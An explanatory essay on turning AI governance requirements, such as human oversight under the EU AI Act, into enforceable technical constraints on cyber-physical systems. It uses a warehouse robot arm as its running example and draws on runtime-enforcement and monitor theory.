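# Building AI governance rules into cyber-physical systems as enforceable technical constraints

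## What would it mean to build a governance framework into a machine?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and organisational practices that determine how people design, oversee and answer for AI systems. Most of it depends on documents and human oversight. A manufacturer writes a risk assessment, an auditor reads it, and a supervisor watches the system run. When an AI system controls a machine, engineers can also build some of the rules into the machine itself, so that it cannot carry out a forbidden movement whatever its software computes. How much of a governance framework they can build in this way is an open question.

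### A robot arm near people

One example is a warehouse robot arm that lifts parcels out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor belt. Several times an hour, a worker steps up to the arm to clear a jam or pick up something it dropped. A camera and a depth sensor above the bin produce images many times a second, and encoders in the joints measure the arm's posture. Perception software uses these readings to estimate where the parcels, the arm and any people are. A trained model uses that estimate to select a parcel, a grip and a path. A motion controller breaks the path into a stream of speed and torque commands, and drive electronics convert each command into current in the joint motors. As the arm moves, the sensors measure the changed scene and the cycle repeats.

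Engineers call this a cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses and acts on the physical world in a continuous loop. Cars, drones and power plants are other examples. The motors are actuators, the parts that turn a command into a physical effect. Brakes and valves are also actuators.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, describes how an error at one stage alters the inputs and decisions that later stages depend on. In the warehouse, the perception software might classify a crouching worker's back as a parcel. The model would then produce a sound path to the worker, and the motion controller would follow it precisely.

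### Three frameworks, one of them law

A governance framework is a law, standard or set of principles that sets out how people must design, oversee and account for an AI system. Three come up often in this field.

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. The provider, the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market, must manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logging, give users adequate information, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. The deployer, the firm that uses the system, has its own duties. These duties are binding, and member states must set penalties for breaches. The arm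 comes under them indirectly, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed AI in machinery from the Act's direct reach and obliges the European Commission to write matching requirements into EU machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups AI risk management under four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and what could go wrong), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). It is voluntary, and NIST has no power to punish anyone who ignores it.

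ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. Such a system is not software but the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

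For an engineer, the important difference between these frameworks is whether their requirements describe the organisation or the system. ISO/IEC 42001 places its requirements on the organisation, so a warehouse operator could be certified under it without anyone changing the arm's wiring. Most of the outcomes in the NIST framework also describe what an organisation has in place. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are closer to a design brief, since many of them describe the system itself.

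### One requirement, four products

Human oversight shows how wide the choice is. The Act's text as of 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on a machine's output (automation bias), and interpret that output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. A safe state is the condition a system should enter when it cannot safely continue. For the arm, this usually means standing still with the brakes on.

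Article 14 lets the provider meet these requirements with measures it builds into the system "when technically feasible", measures it identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. The same provision could therefore lead to very different measures for the warehouse arm.

A firm could protect people near a robot arm with a written procedure, which might require a trained supervisor to watch the arm on every shift and pause it before anyone crosses the yellow line on the floor. It could also keep an audit record by having the arm's software log each movement, stop and override, which an auditor would check against stated criteria some weeks later. A lamp and a buzzer could warn the operator when someone comes within a metre of the moving arm. Or the firm could fit a circuit in which a safety-rated scanner monitors the floor and, when it detects a person within a set distance, a relay cuts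 power to the motors and the brakes close. Pressing a red button triggers the same relay.

A tired worker might walk up to the arm in mid-swing. If the firm has only the procedure, the outcome depends on whether the supervisor is looking. If it has only the log, the auditor reads about the event afterwards. The buzzer gives everyone a moment to react. With any of these, the arm can still hit the worker. The circuit stops the arm even if the model has just commanded it to move.

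No human oversees anything when the scanner trips the relay, so it would be premature to call the circuit the strongest form of oversight. The red button is closer to the wording of Article 14, but it doesn't help a supervisor understand the arm or avoid trusting it too much.

*Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* (Ono, 2026), an opinion piece by the founder of a Japanese company, describes governance as a pyramid with three layers. Executives at the top decide which risks are acceptable and what may not be delegated to an algorithm. Designers in the middle turn those decisions into stop rules, safe states and points where a human must approve. Frontline workers at the base have the authority to override the machine. Ono offers no data to support the scheme, but it helps show where the proposal to build rules into machines fits. The proposal concerns the middle layer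 and leaves open what happens to the other two.

### The parts of a built-in rule

The relay circuit is an example of an architectural constraint, a limit in a system's hardware or software that blocks or changes a forbidden action before it takes effect. Training the arm's model to keep away from people is not one, however well it works, because the model could still output a dangerous path and nothing later in the system would stop it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, observe that many robot systems keep their safety rules in prompts, task policies or improvised controller code, where the rules are hard to audit or carry over to another robot. They propose a separate software layer that determines whether the AI agent's suggested actions go ahead.

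A constraint acts at an enforcement point, the place in the system where something checks a proposed action before it goes further. The arm has several possible enforcement points. A check between the model and the motion controller can examine a whole path before the arm starts to move. A check on the motor's power supply can't examine the path and can do little except leave the current on or cut it, but it applies to every movement.

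It also needs a predicate, which is a condition that software can evaluate as true or false. "A person is within one metre" is a predicate if a sensor supplies a distance $d(t)$ at each moment $t$, because the software can then test whether $d(t) < 1$ metre. "A human effectively oversees the arm" is not a predicate as it stands, because no sensor reading can show whether it is true.

Once the software has evaluated the predicate, it can do more than allow or block an action. In the design by Qin and colleagues, a policy check returns one of four results: allow, modify, deny or escalate. The arm might move at full speed when nobody is near, slow down when someone is three metres away, and stay still when someone is one metre away. If the scanner's readings make no sense, the arm might stay still until a supervisor responds.

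### Preventing a violation and punishing it

Computer scientists faced the choice between blocking and punishing violations well before language models were connected to robots. In multi-agent systems, where many independent programs trade, bid or negotiate in a shared environment, they needed rules for programs whose internal workings they could not inspect or alter. *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2007) describes two ways to put such rules into effect. The first, regimentation, makes violations impossible, while the second leaves them possible but attaches a reaction, such as a fine.

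They call the alternative to regimentation "enforcement", which is confusing because engineers use "runtime enforcement" to mean almost the opposite. In runtime enforcement, a system's actions are checked while it operates, and those that break a rule are blocked, changed or delayed. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) uses a clearer term, "sanctioning", and explains that regimentation rules out violations but limits the agents' autonomy, while sanctioning only discourages violations.

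Chess is the standard illustration. A chess program will not let a player move a rook diagonally, so the rule is regimented. In a tournament hall the player's hand can put the rook anywhere, and a referee has to notice and order the move back. That requires extra rules, some telling the referee to check and others prescribing the reaction, and the referee may break those too, so the tournament needs a committee above the referee. Grossi and colleagues compress this into a formula. If $S$ is the set of rules that someone wants to put into effect, then

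$$\text{Implement}(S) = \text{Enforce}(S \setminus \text{Regiment}(S)).$$

Someone must still put into effect every rule that the system does not make impossible to break, along with the further rules for checking compliance and responding to breaches. In the warehouse, either a relay enforces the rule "the arm must not move while a person is within one metre", or the rule needs a monthly log review, a penalty for breaches, and a way to ensure that the review takes place.

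Despite the advantages of regimentation, the same researchers expected designers to regiment only a small number of rules. One reason is that regimentation can be inefficient. A postal service could eliminate damaged deliveries by making every courier wait until the addressee has opened the parcel and approved the contents, but this would make deliveries very slow. Another reason is that violations are sometimes useful. A technician freeing a colleague's sleeve from the gripper may need to move the arm with a person well inside one metre. Some rules also cannot be regimented. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give the example of the duty to return a library book within two weeks, which no library can make physically impossible to breach.

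They also describe a middle course, in which the system lets an action happen and undoes it if the result breaks a rule. A database can roll back a bad update this way, but the arm mostly can't undo what it has done. Qin and colleagues point out that a dropped object or a collision has lasting physical effects, unlike a blocked message in a software system.

A sanction for what a machine does never reaches the machine. Hildebrandt's *Legal Norm* defines a legal norm as one that attaches a legal effect to stated conditions, in the form "if this then that", and binds legal subjects. Here those subjects are the arm's maker and the warehouse firm, and a fine may change what they build or how they staff a shift. Regimenting the rule makes it a different kind of rule. *Monitoring and enforcement as a second-order guidance problem* (Sileno, Boer and van Engers, 2020) distinguishes norms about what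 ought to be, which people can violate, from the "rules" of an infrastructure, which concern what is possible. A worker can argue with a norm or ask for an exception to it, but can do neither with the relay.

### What has to be translated

Building a governance framework into a machine therefore means turning requirements about what people and firms ought to do into limits on what the machine's motors can do. Whether that can work depends on the particular requirement. For each one, we have to ask whether engineers can translate it into a predicate, an enforcement point and a response, how much of its meaning would be lost in the translation, and what would prove that the result works.

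Even within a single article of law, some requirements are probably easier to build into a machine than others. "Interrupt the system through a stop button" is nearly a hardware specification already, while "remain aware of automation bias" describes a person's state of mind. Yang and colleagues find a similar spread across whole frameworks. In their comparison, software auditing carries over unchanged from ordinary AI governance, while real-time monitoring and fail-safe recovery need reformulating for machines that move. Physical safety and hardware auditing have no counterpart in digital AI.

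Attempts to translate law into software have already lost some of its meaning. Qin and colleagues match five articles of the AI Act to components of their software layer. For Article 14, they provide an override interface through which a person can approve an action, take over or force a stop. That covers intervening and interrupting, but their summary of the article omits automation bias, and no component corresponds to it. (They also place robots under point 1 of the Act's Annex III, which in fact covers biometric systems.) They do say that compliance depends on organisational process as well as on architecture. The same difficulty arises outside robotics because laws use open-textured terms. Grossi and colleagues note that a computer system cannot apply even the term "personal data" until someone specifies what counts as personal data in that setting. For the arm, somebody has to decide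 whether "effective" means a button within reach, a stop within half a second, or a supervisor with no other duties.

Proving that a machine complies with a governance rule means showing both that the machine meets its specification and that the specification captures the rule. An engineer can test the first by pressing the red button a thousand times and measuring how long the arm takes to stop, but no instrument can measure whether the specification captures what the legislature meant by effective oversight. Even the engineering proof depends on assumptions about the machine. Qin and colleagues prove that no request reaches the robot in their design without passing the checks, and the proof is short because they assume the robot accepts commands from nowhere else. A real arm may also accept commands through a maintenance port and a handheld controller that technicians use to move it manually.

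## Why might documents, audits and human supervision not be enough?

Turning a governance rule into a circuit takes work, and it can lose part of the rule's meaning. People who think it is worth doing anyway usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A machine's action can take effect before a person has time to review it.
2. Some of those effects are permanent.
3. A document does not change what the machine is able to do.
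4. Therefore some rules have to act at the moment of execution, when a command is about to become a movement.

The conclusion applies only to some rules, and even then it depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The harm must be bad enough that preventing it is better than compensating for it afterwards, and the machine must be able to detect in time that it is about to break the rule. Both are plausible when a worker is standing in the path of the warehouse arm. The first doesn't hold when the arm puts a parcel on the wrong conveyor belt, because someone can move the parcel afterwards.

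A firm can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without altering its robot arm. Koch (2026), in the preprint *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, makes the same point about AI agents that lack meaningful controls at run time. Mavračić, in *Governing AI that actually listens*, an opinion piece by a company's founding director, complains that risk registers, checklists and later reviews apply to the organisation but not to the AI itself. His example is a medical device that monitors a patient's glucose at 2 a.m. and decides whether to give insulin. A rule inside the device could hold back a risky dose and alert a clinician, which a checklist can't do.

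The idea that a system's design can regulate people is much older. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a magazine essay better known as "Code Is Law", argued that software and hardware regulate life online. The internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying the sender, which made it hard for governments to control who said what, but engineers could add protocols that made such control easy. A website could check that a visitor is an adult with a certificate that reveals only that fact, or with one that also reveals the visitor's name and address. Lessig meant this largely as a warning that if the public has no part in choosing what code does, programmers will make the choice alone. Whoever sets the arm's limit at one metre is also making a rule for the workers.

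### The claim of a category error

*When AI Acts on Matter* (Turk, 2026) gives the strongest version of the argument, though it is a working paper in the open repository Zenodo and has not been peer reviewed. Turk argues that documentation, audits, explainability and human oversight suit systems whose errors people can find and correct afterwards. When AI controls a physical process, the risk is concentrated at the moment of execution, because the system acts at machine speed on incomplete information and nobody can undo the result. Turk therefore calls it a "category error" to treat physical AI as an extension of software governance.

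The paper points to recurring failure patterns in industry, energy and healthcare, and concludes that governance should shift from oversight to "execution control". This means using deterministic limits (the same inputs always produce the same decision) to prevent or reduce movement whenever conditions fall outside defined bounds.

This goes well beyond the four-step argument, because documents and audits could still be the right tools for some rules even if others must act at the moment of execution. The premises also don't distinguish physical machines from software. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, make almost the same argument about AI in ordinary business computing. They cite a security report of attackers moving from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds, too fast for a person to read an alert, evaluate it and withdraw access. They propose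 an automated gateway that would decide in under 100 milliseconds, a theoretical design that they have not tested. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) applies the speed argument to software agents that send emails and execute trades.

The second premise is true of some actions on both sides of Turk's line. An email to the wrong person can be as hard to take back as a dropped box, and many physical mistakes are easy to fix. Machines that move heavy things near people probably take more actions that are fast and permanent, but that is a difference of degree, so "category error" seems too strong.

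### How far a machine moves before a person reacts

Suppose a machine moves at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and its supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react. The machine covers $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ metres before the supervisor does anything. More generally, a supervisor can prevent a collision only if

$$v\,t + s < D,$$

where $v$ is the machine's speed, $t$ is the time the person needs to notice the problem and act, $s$ is the distance the machine needs to stop, and $D$ is its distance from whatever it would hit.

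The 1.5 seconds is only an assumption. The extensive evidence on how quickly people take over from automation comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of their 520 average times, one for each experimental condition, was 2.72 seconds. The table shows how far a machine moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel in some of the times the paper reports.

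| Condition | Average time to take over | Distance at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest single condition | 0.69 s | 1.0 m |
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 3.4 m |
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 4.1 m |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s | 5.4 m |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 5.9 m |

An arm moving at this speed covers one metre in about 0.67 seconds. That is slightly less than the fastest of the 520 averages, which measure only the time until the driver begins to brake.

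These times don't apply directly to a warehouse. A driver has to find the pedals and judge the traffic, whereas a supervisor may already have a thumb on the stop button. The averages also depend on how much time the experimenters allowed. Drivers given a lot of time took 1.35 seconds longer than drivers given little, so they probably chose some of the delay.

Other features of the data make people look faster than they would be at work. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the same researchers, note that participants knew they were in an experiment and that an average hides individuals who were much slower. These slower individuals matter most because they are the ones who crash.

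The analysis also measured how fast drivers took over, but not how well. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier review of eleven studies, by Radlmayr and Bengler, which found that drivers with more time took over later but better, and considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. A machine moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 10.5 metres in that time.

The first premise therefore holds for the arm and for any machine that is close to people relative to its speed. It does not hold for a cart moving at the same speed down 30 metres of empty aisle, which gives its supervisor 20 seconds. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) state the condition by comparing the time until harm occurs with the time a person needs to understand and react. They apply the same test to automatic controls, which also take time. If the scanner and relay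 need a tenth of a second, the arm travels another 15 centimetres before the brakes begin to close.

### What happens to the people who supervise

Supervisors can also fail when they have plenty of time. Automation bias might lead them to accept a wrong output, or to stop checking because no alarm has sounded. Manheim and Homewood list related problems, including alert fatigue, boredom, and skills that fade from lack of practice. They note that the concern is old, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). They also object to firms that blame complacency for problems caused by a conflict between safety and operational goals.

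In some systems, the person "in the loop" only approves results that the computer has already produced, which Manheim and Homewood describe as a veneer of oversight on an automated process. A worker who presses "resume" forty times a shift may be in this position. In other systems, the supervisor has a real role, but only while the system is used as its designers expected. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety depends on a driver who can take over in heavy rain. That protection disappears if someone uses the car to transport children.

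*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The paper opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges.

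Her longer example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so coolant drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the coverage neglected the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

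Three Mile Island is mixed evidence for built-in constraints. A journalist who covered it said years later that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone, which seems to support limits that nobody can override. But the automatic protection also failed, because the relief valve stuck and because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators mostly lacked accurate information. Speed was not the main difficulty, since the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours.

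Relying on human supervision can also be unfair. If a firm tells a supervisor to watch a robot arm she cannot realistically stop, she provides very little protection but can be blamed for an accident, a problem known as the moral crumple zone. Stanford Law School's post *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* says that supervisors need enough information, time, training and authority to intervene.

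Better design can improve supervision. Drivers who had already faced one takeover in an experiment responded a second faster the next time, according to Zhang and colleagues. The size of some other gains is less certain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, attributes a 64.7% reduction in takeover time to warnings, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons within studies, a warning saved 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of their overall average takeover time. Even very simple reactions take a while. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants who only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign needed 0.87 seconds on average, by which time the arm would already have moved a metre.

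### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood think that much of the confusion about supervising AI comes from using "control" and "oversight" as synonyms. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during an action to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent the next one. Oversight can prevent failures only through some form of control.

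In the warehouse, the relay provides control and the monthly log review provides oversight. The supervisor who watches the arm provides active oversight, but she can protect people only if she has a working pause button. Turk's proposed shift from oversight to execution control would therefore strengthen prevention, but it would leave nobody responsible for finding out why the arm keeps stopping or whether one metre was the right distance.

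Manheim and Homewood say that control depends on either immediate human judgement or limits defined in advance. To do without the human, engineers must formalise every situation in which the limits need to apply. They do this routinely for simple systems such as fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. This is much harder when the setting changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended, as it may be for a general-purpose robot. Manheim and Homewood warn against treating either control or oversight as sufficient, and they accept that meaningful supervision may be impossible for some systems.

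### Three replies

Critics can reply that machines are already governed by more than paperwork. Product-safety law has long required manufacturers to fit physical safeguards. Manheim and Homewood mention safety cages around industrial robots, dose limits in infusion pumps, and autopilots that crews may use only within specified altitudes and speeds. The World Economic Forum counts more than 30 safety and cybersecurity standards that apply to physical AI in *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026). Turk's list of existing mechanisms, which includes documentation, audits, explainability and human oversight, describes AI governance better than it describes the rules for machinery.

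I think this reply refutes the contrast but not the conclusion, because cages and dose limits are themselves rules that act at the moment of execution. The old safeguards also may not cover what is new. According to the World Economic Forum, most of those 30 standards assume predictable systems without AI. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, goes further, calling keeping robots from bumping into people a solved problem and arguing that current work leaves the AI model's own decisions unguarded. "Solved" is probably too generous, but the distinction is useful, because an arm that never comes within a metre of anyone could still put a leaking can of solvent beside a heater.

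Another reply is that audits do change what machines can do, but later. An auditor who finds twelve near misses in the arm's log can get the firm to move the scanner before another occurs. Manheim and Homewood say that reviewing failures afterwards gives managers a reason to reduce risks in advance, helps a firm avoid repeating a failure, and warns other firms. Good records make such reviews possible. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, explains that without them investigators struggle to tell whether a failure began in perception, the model's reasoning, the safety layer, the controller or the surroundings.

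The third premise is therefore true only in a narrow sense. A document doesn't stop a robot arm's movement today, but it may lead to a different limit on the arm next month. That change would come too late for the first person the arm hits. It also depends on someone looking for failures, and Manheim and Homewood point out that firms have incentives not to search very hard for their own.

Many governance duties do not concern the moment of action. No relay can decide whether a firm should use a robot arm, or who must compensate an injured worker. Koch makes a similar point about requirements such as fairness and proportionality, which need judgement in context and would lose much of their meaning as fixed rules. Koch would reserve run-time intervention for cases where the system can observe the relevant facts, the rule is clear-cut, and a later review would come too late.

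Most advocates of built-in rules accept that these rules do not replace documents, audits and human supervision. *The Two Boundaries* calls structural governance necessary but not sufficient. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a contribution to the EU discussion platform Futurium, proposes withholding the cryptographic keys that an AI output needs before it can take effect, and describes this as a complement to existing safeguards. Yang and colleagues, writing about physical systems, still consider comprehensive documentation and continuous human oversight essential.

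A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these replies. If a machine can cause permanent harm faster than anyone can respond, a rule against that harm has to be enforced through the machine, whatever else the firm documents or reviews. But this does not establish Turk's stronger claim that documents, audits and oversight are the wrong kind of governance for physical AI.

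## Which governance requirements can be enforced while a machine runs?

Computer security researchers answered much of this question long before anyone connected a language model to a robot. They studied which rules a monitor can enforce if it checks a program step by step and intervenes just before a breach. Firewalls and operating systems contain such monitors, and the scanner and relay on the warehouse arm form a very simple one. The results show that these monitors can't enforce some governance requirements, however good the engineering is. They also suggest that machines are harder to govern this way than programs, because suspending a program doesn't stop time or a machine's momentum.

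### What a monitor can do by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take and either allows the step or terminates the program. The monitor can use everything the program has done so far, but it has no information about later steps or what the program would have done with different inputs.

Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone, without any comparison with other runs. Later events must not be able to repair a breach. And every breach must show after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call a rule that meets these conditions a safety property. If $P$ is the set of runs that comply with the rule, then $P$ is a safety property when

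$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P,$$

where $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma[..i]$ is its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ is any continuation. In words, every run that breaks the rule contains a definite moment after which nothing can make the run compliant.

The condition about repair is needed because the monitor has no information about what the program will do later. Suppose a rule tolerated a breach as long as the program repaired it later. If the monitor let the breach pass, the program might stop before repairing it, and the finished run would break the rule.

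One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has to store only whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor terminates the program the first time it tries to send a message.

Whether a rule is a "safety property" depends on its form, not its purpose. "Never print on a Tuesday" is a safety property, although it protects nobody. "The arm must eventually release a trapped hand" is not one, because however long we record the arm, it could still release the hand after the recording ends. Computer scientists call a rule that requires something good to happen eventually a liveness property. Halting the machine can't make that happen. In another of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent a seller's software from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the software deliver, because the software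 can stop.

### Editing commands

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. It proves that these "edit automata" can enforce everything a halting monitor can, as well as some rules that are not safety properties.

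Much of the monitor's extra power comes from its ability to delay actions. For example, a rule might require a program that takes any action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions but reports to the program that they succeeded, then releases them when the program performs the audit. If the program never performs the audit, none of the actions takes effect.

Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for actions that need a response from outside. A monitor can't hold back an email until it has seen the reply, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. It also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on timing. Most commands to the arm's motors have both problems. If a monitor held back ten seconds of commands and then released them all, the arm would reach for a parcel that might have moved, through a space where somebody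 might now be standing.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint about software agents, proves a limit on monitors that must rule on each action before it happens. If actions are irreversible and the monitor must not disturb any compliant run, it can enforce only safety properties. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that has to decide at once can't, because it can't recall a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would also stop customers who would have confirmed.

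Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no outside effect. That is reasonable for sending an email, but an arm swinging at 1.5 metres per second keeps moving when a monitor blocks its next command. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) covers a closer case. Its programs must produce an output at every tick, so the monitor may change an output but may not block or delay it. A monitor on the arm likewise has to replace a dangerous command with a safer one.

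Inserting commands therefore remains useful for machines, even though holding commands back mostly does not. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, describe a car whose cruise control must keep it more than 10 metres behind the car in front. The controller is faulty and keeps issuing commands to accelerate, so without a monitor the gap falls below 10 metres. Their monitor calculates how the gap will change between one command and the next. It delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap has grown to 100 metres, and suppresses a later one when the gap is 79 metres. When the gap is shrinking and the controller has issued no new command, the monitor inserts commands to hold the speed and then to slow down.

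A monitor that waited until the gap was 10 metres and then cut the engine would probably act too late, because the car would still be closing on the one ahead. Prediction solves this problem only under an assumption about the rest of the world, which in the example is that the car in front drives at a constant 50 km/h.

### Events that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Even some safety properties are unenforceable by a monitor that can only halt the system, because it can't prevent the events that would break them. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) build this limit into the theory by separating actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick.

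They compare two rules with time limits. One forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by counting ticks and refusing logins until the time is up. The other requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If the time runs out without a delivery, the next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick by halting the system. Schneider had already noticed this problem with maximum waiting times. A monitor can enforce a maximum wait measured in program steps, because it can prevent the next step, but it can't enforce one measured in seconds.

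Basin and colleagues prove that, apart from two technical conditions, a halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if it can prevent the event that completes each breach. If the rule can be expressed as a finite-state machine, a program can determine whether it passes this test. This can take a lot of computation, but it lets a designer find out before building anything whether the rule needs a stronger monitor.

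### Four rules for the warehouse arm

**A speed limit near people.** Suppose the arm must never move faster than 0.25 metres per second while a person is within one metre. With $d(t)$ for the person's distance and $v(t)$ for the arm's speed, the rule is

$$d(t) < 1\ \text{m} \;\Rightarrow\; v(t) \le 0.25\ \text{m/s}.$$

This is a safety property, since a single moment of excess speed proves a breach. A monitor can prevent the arm from speeding up beside a person, but it cannot stop a person from stepping within one metre of an arm that is already moving at 1.5 metres per second. The arm then breaks the rule even if the monitor brakes immediately, because braking takes time. So no monitor can guarantee the rule as it stands.

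Engineers can get around this by making the arm slow down earlier. Assume that the arm needs $t_r = 0.1$ seconds to react and then slows at $b = 3$ metres per second squared. Assume too that the person and the arm are heading straight for each other, at $u = 1.5$ and $v_0 = 1.5$ metres per second. The arm must begin to react when the person is still at distance

$$D = 1 + u\left(t_r + \frac{v_0 - 0.25}{b}\right) + v_0 t_r + \frac{v_0^2 - 0.25^2}{2b} \approx 2.3\ \text{m}.$$

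The term with $u$ is the distance the person walks while the arm reacts and slows, and the last two terms are the distance the arm travels in that time. All the values are illustrative.

Schneider points out that a monitor which enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may also forbid harmless behaviour. Here the arm slows for everyone who comes within 2.3 metres, including people only walking past. The guarantee also holds only if nobody runs and the scanner detects everyone in time. If a worker walks out from behind a stack of pallets 1.5 metres from the arm, the arm will probably still be moving too fast when the worker is one metre away.

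**Returning control.** "When a worker asks for manual control, the arm must eventually hand it over" is a liveness property. An arm that has kept a worker waiting all afternoon has not yet violated it, so the rule gives the worker little protection. Adding a two-second deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the arm still can't enforce it, because the breach occurs when time runs out, whether or not the arm is moving. If the monitor cuts the power after 1.9 seconds, the arm stops but the worker still doesn't have control of it.

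The monitor has to be able to perform the handover itself, for instance by switching the motor drives from the planning software to the handheld controller. This is an insertion, which the monitor can make only if engineers have given it the means. Ligatti and colleagues mention monitors that can't insert an action because they lack a secret key. The arm's monitor could similarly lack a necessary wire. No monitor can make the worker ready to take over, and drivers in the takeover experiments had trouble being ready.

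A weaker rule is easier to enforce. If the rule only forbids the arm from starting new movements of its own between the request and the handover, a monitor can enforce it by blocking those movements.

**Equal treatment.** Suppose the firm promises that the arm hands over control to short workers as quickly as to tall ones. No single handover can break that promise, because a two-second wait is fair if everyone else also waits about two seconds. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of such rules. An ordinary rule is a set $P$ of permitted runs, and a system complies if $T \subseteq P$, where $T$ is the set of all its possible runs. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of permitted systems, each represented by its set of possible runs, and a system complies if $T \in \mathbf{H}$.

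If a contract requires the mean response time in each run to stay below one second, an inspector can check each run separately. But if the requirement applies to the mean over all runs, a monitor with access to only one run can't determine whether the requirement is met, because a slow run may be acceptable as long as the others are fast enough.

Whether a property involves one run or several affects evidence as well as enforcement. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a single record from a system whose workings are hidden generally can't establish a property that relates several runs. Knowledge of the system can lift this limit. For example, if engineers can show that the handover circuit receives no information about who pressed the button, they have ruled out one source of unequal treatment without comparing any runs. Other sources could remain, such as a button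 mounted too high for short workers.

Equal treatment can be enforced at runtime in at least some cases. *Fairness Shields* (2024) treats a fixed number of decisions as one run. Its shield receives each person's group, the AI system's recommendation and the penalty for changing it. The shield then makes the final decision, so that the outcomes meet a set fairness limit by the end of the run with the lowest total penalty. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) compares several shield designs and finds that they differ a lot in how often they intervene. Designs that aim for the strict long-term target throughout override more decisions than designs that only stay within a looser running target.

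Shields suit decisions such as loan applications, where software can change a "no" to a "yes". On the arm, a shield could not shorten anyone's wait below what the hardware allows, so it would have to equalise waiting times mainly by delaying the faster group. It would also have to identify each worker's group. If the scanner detects short workers later than tall ones, a shield cannot make those detections earlier, so the firm has to find the problem through testing and fix the scanner.

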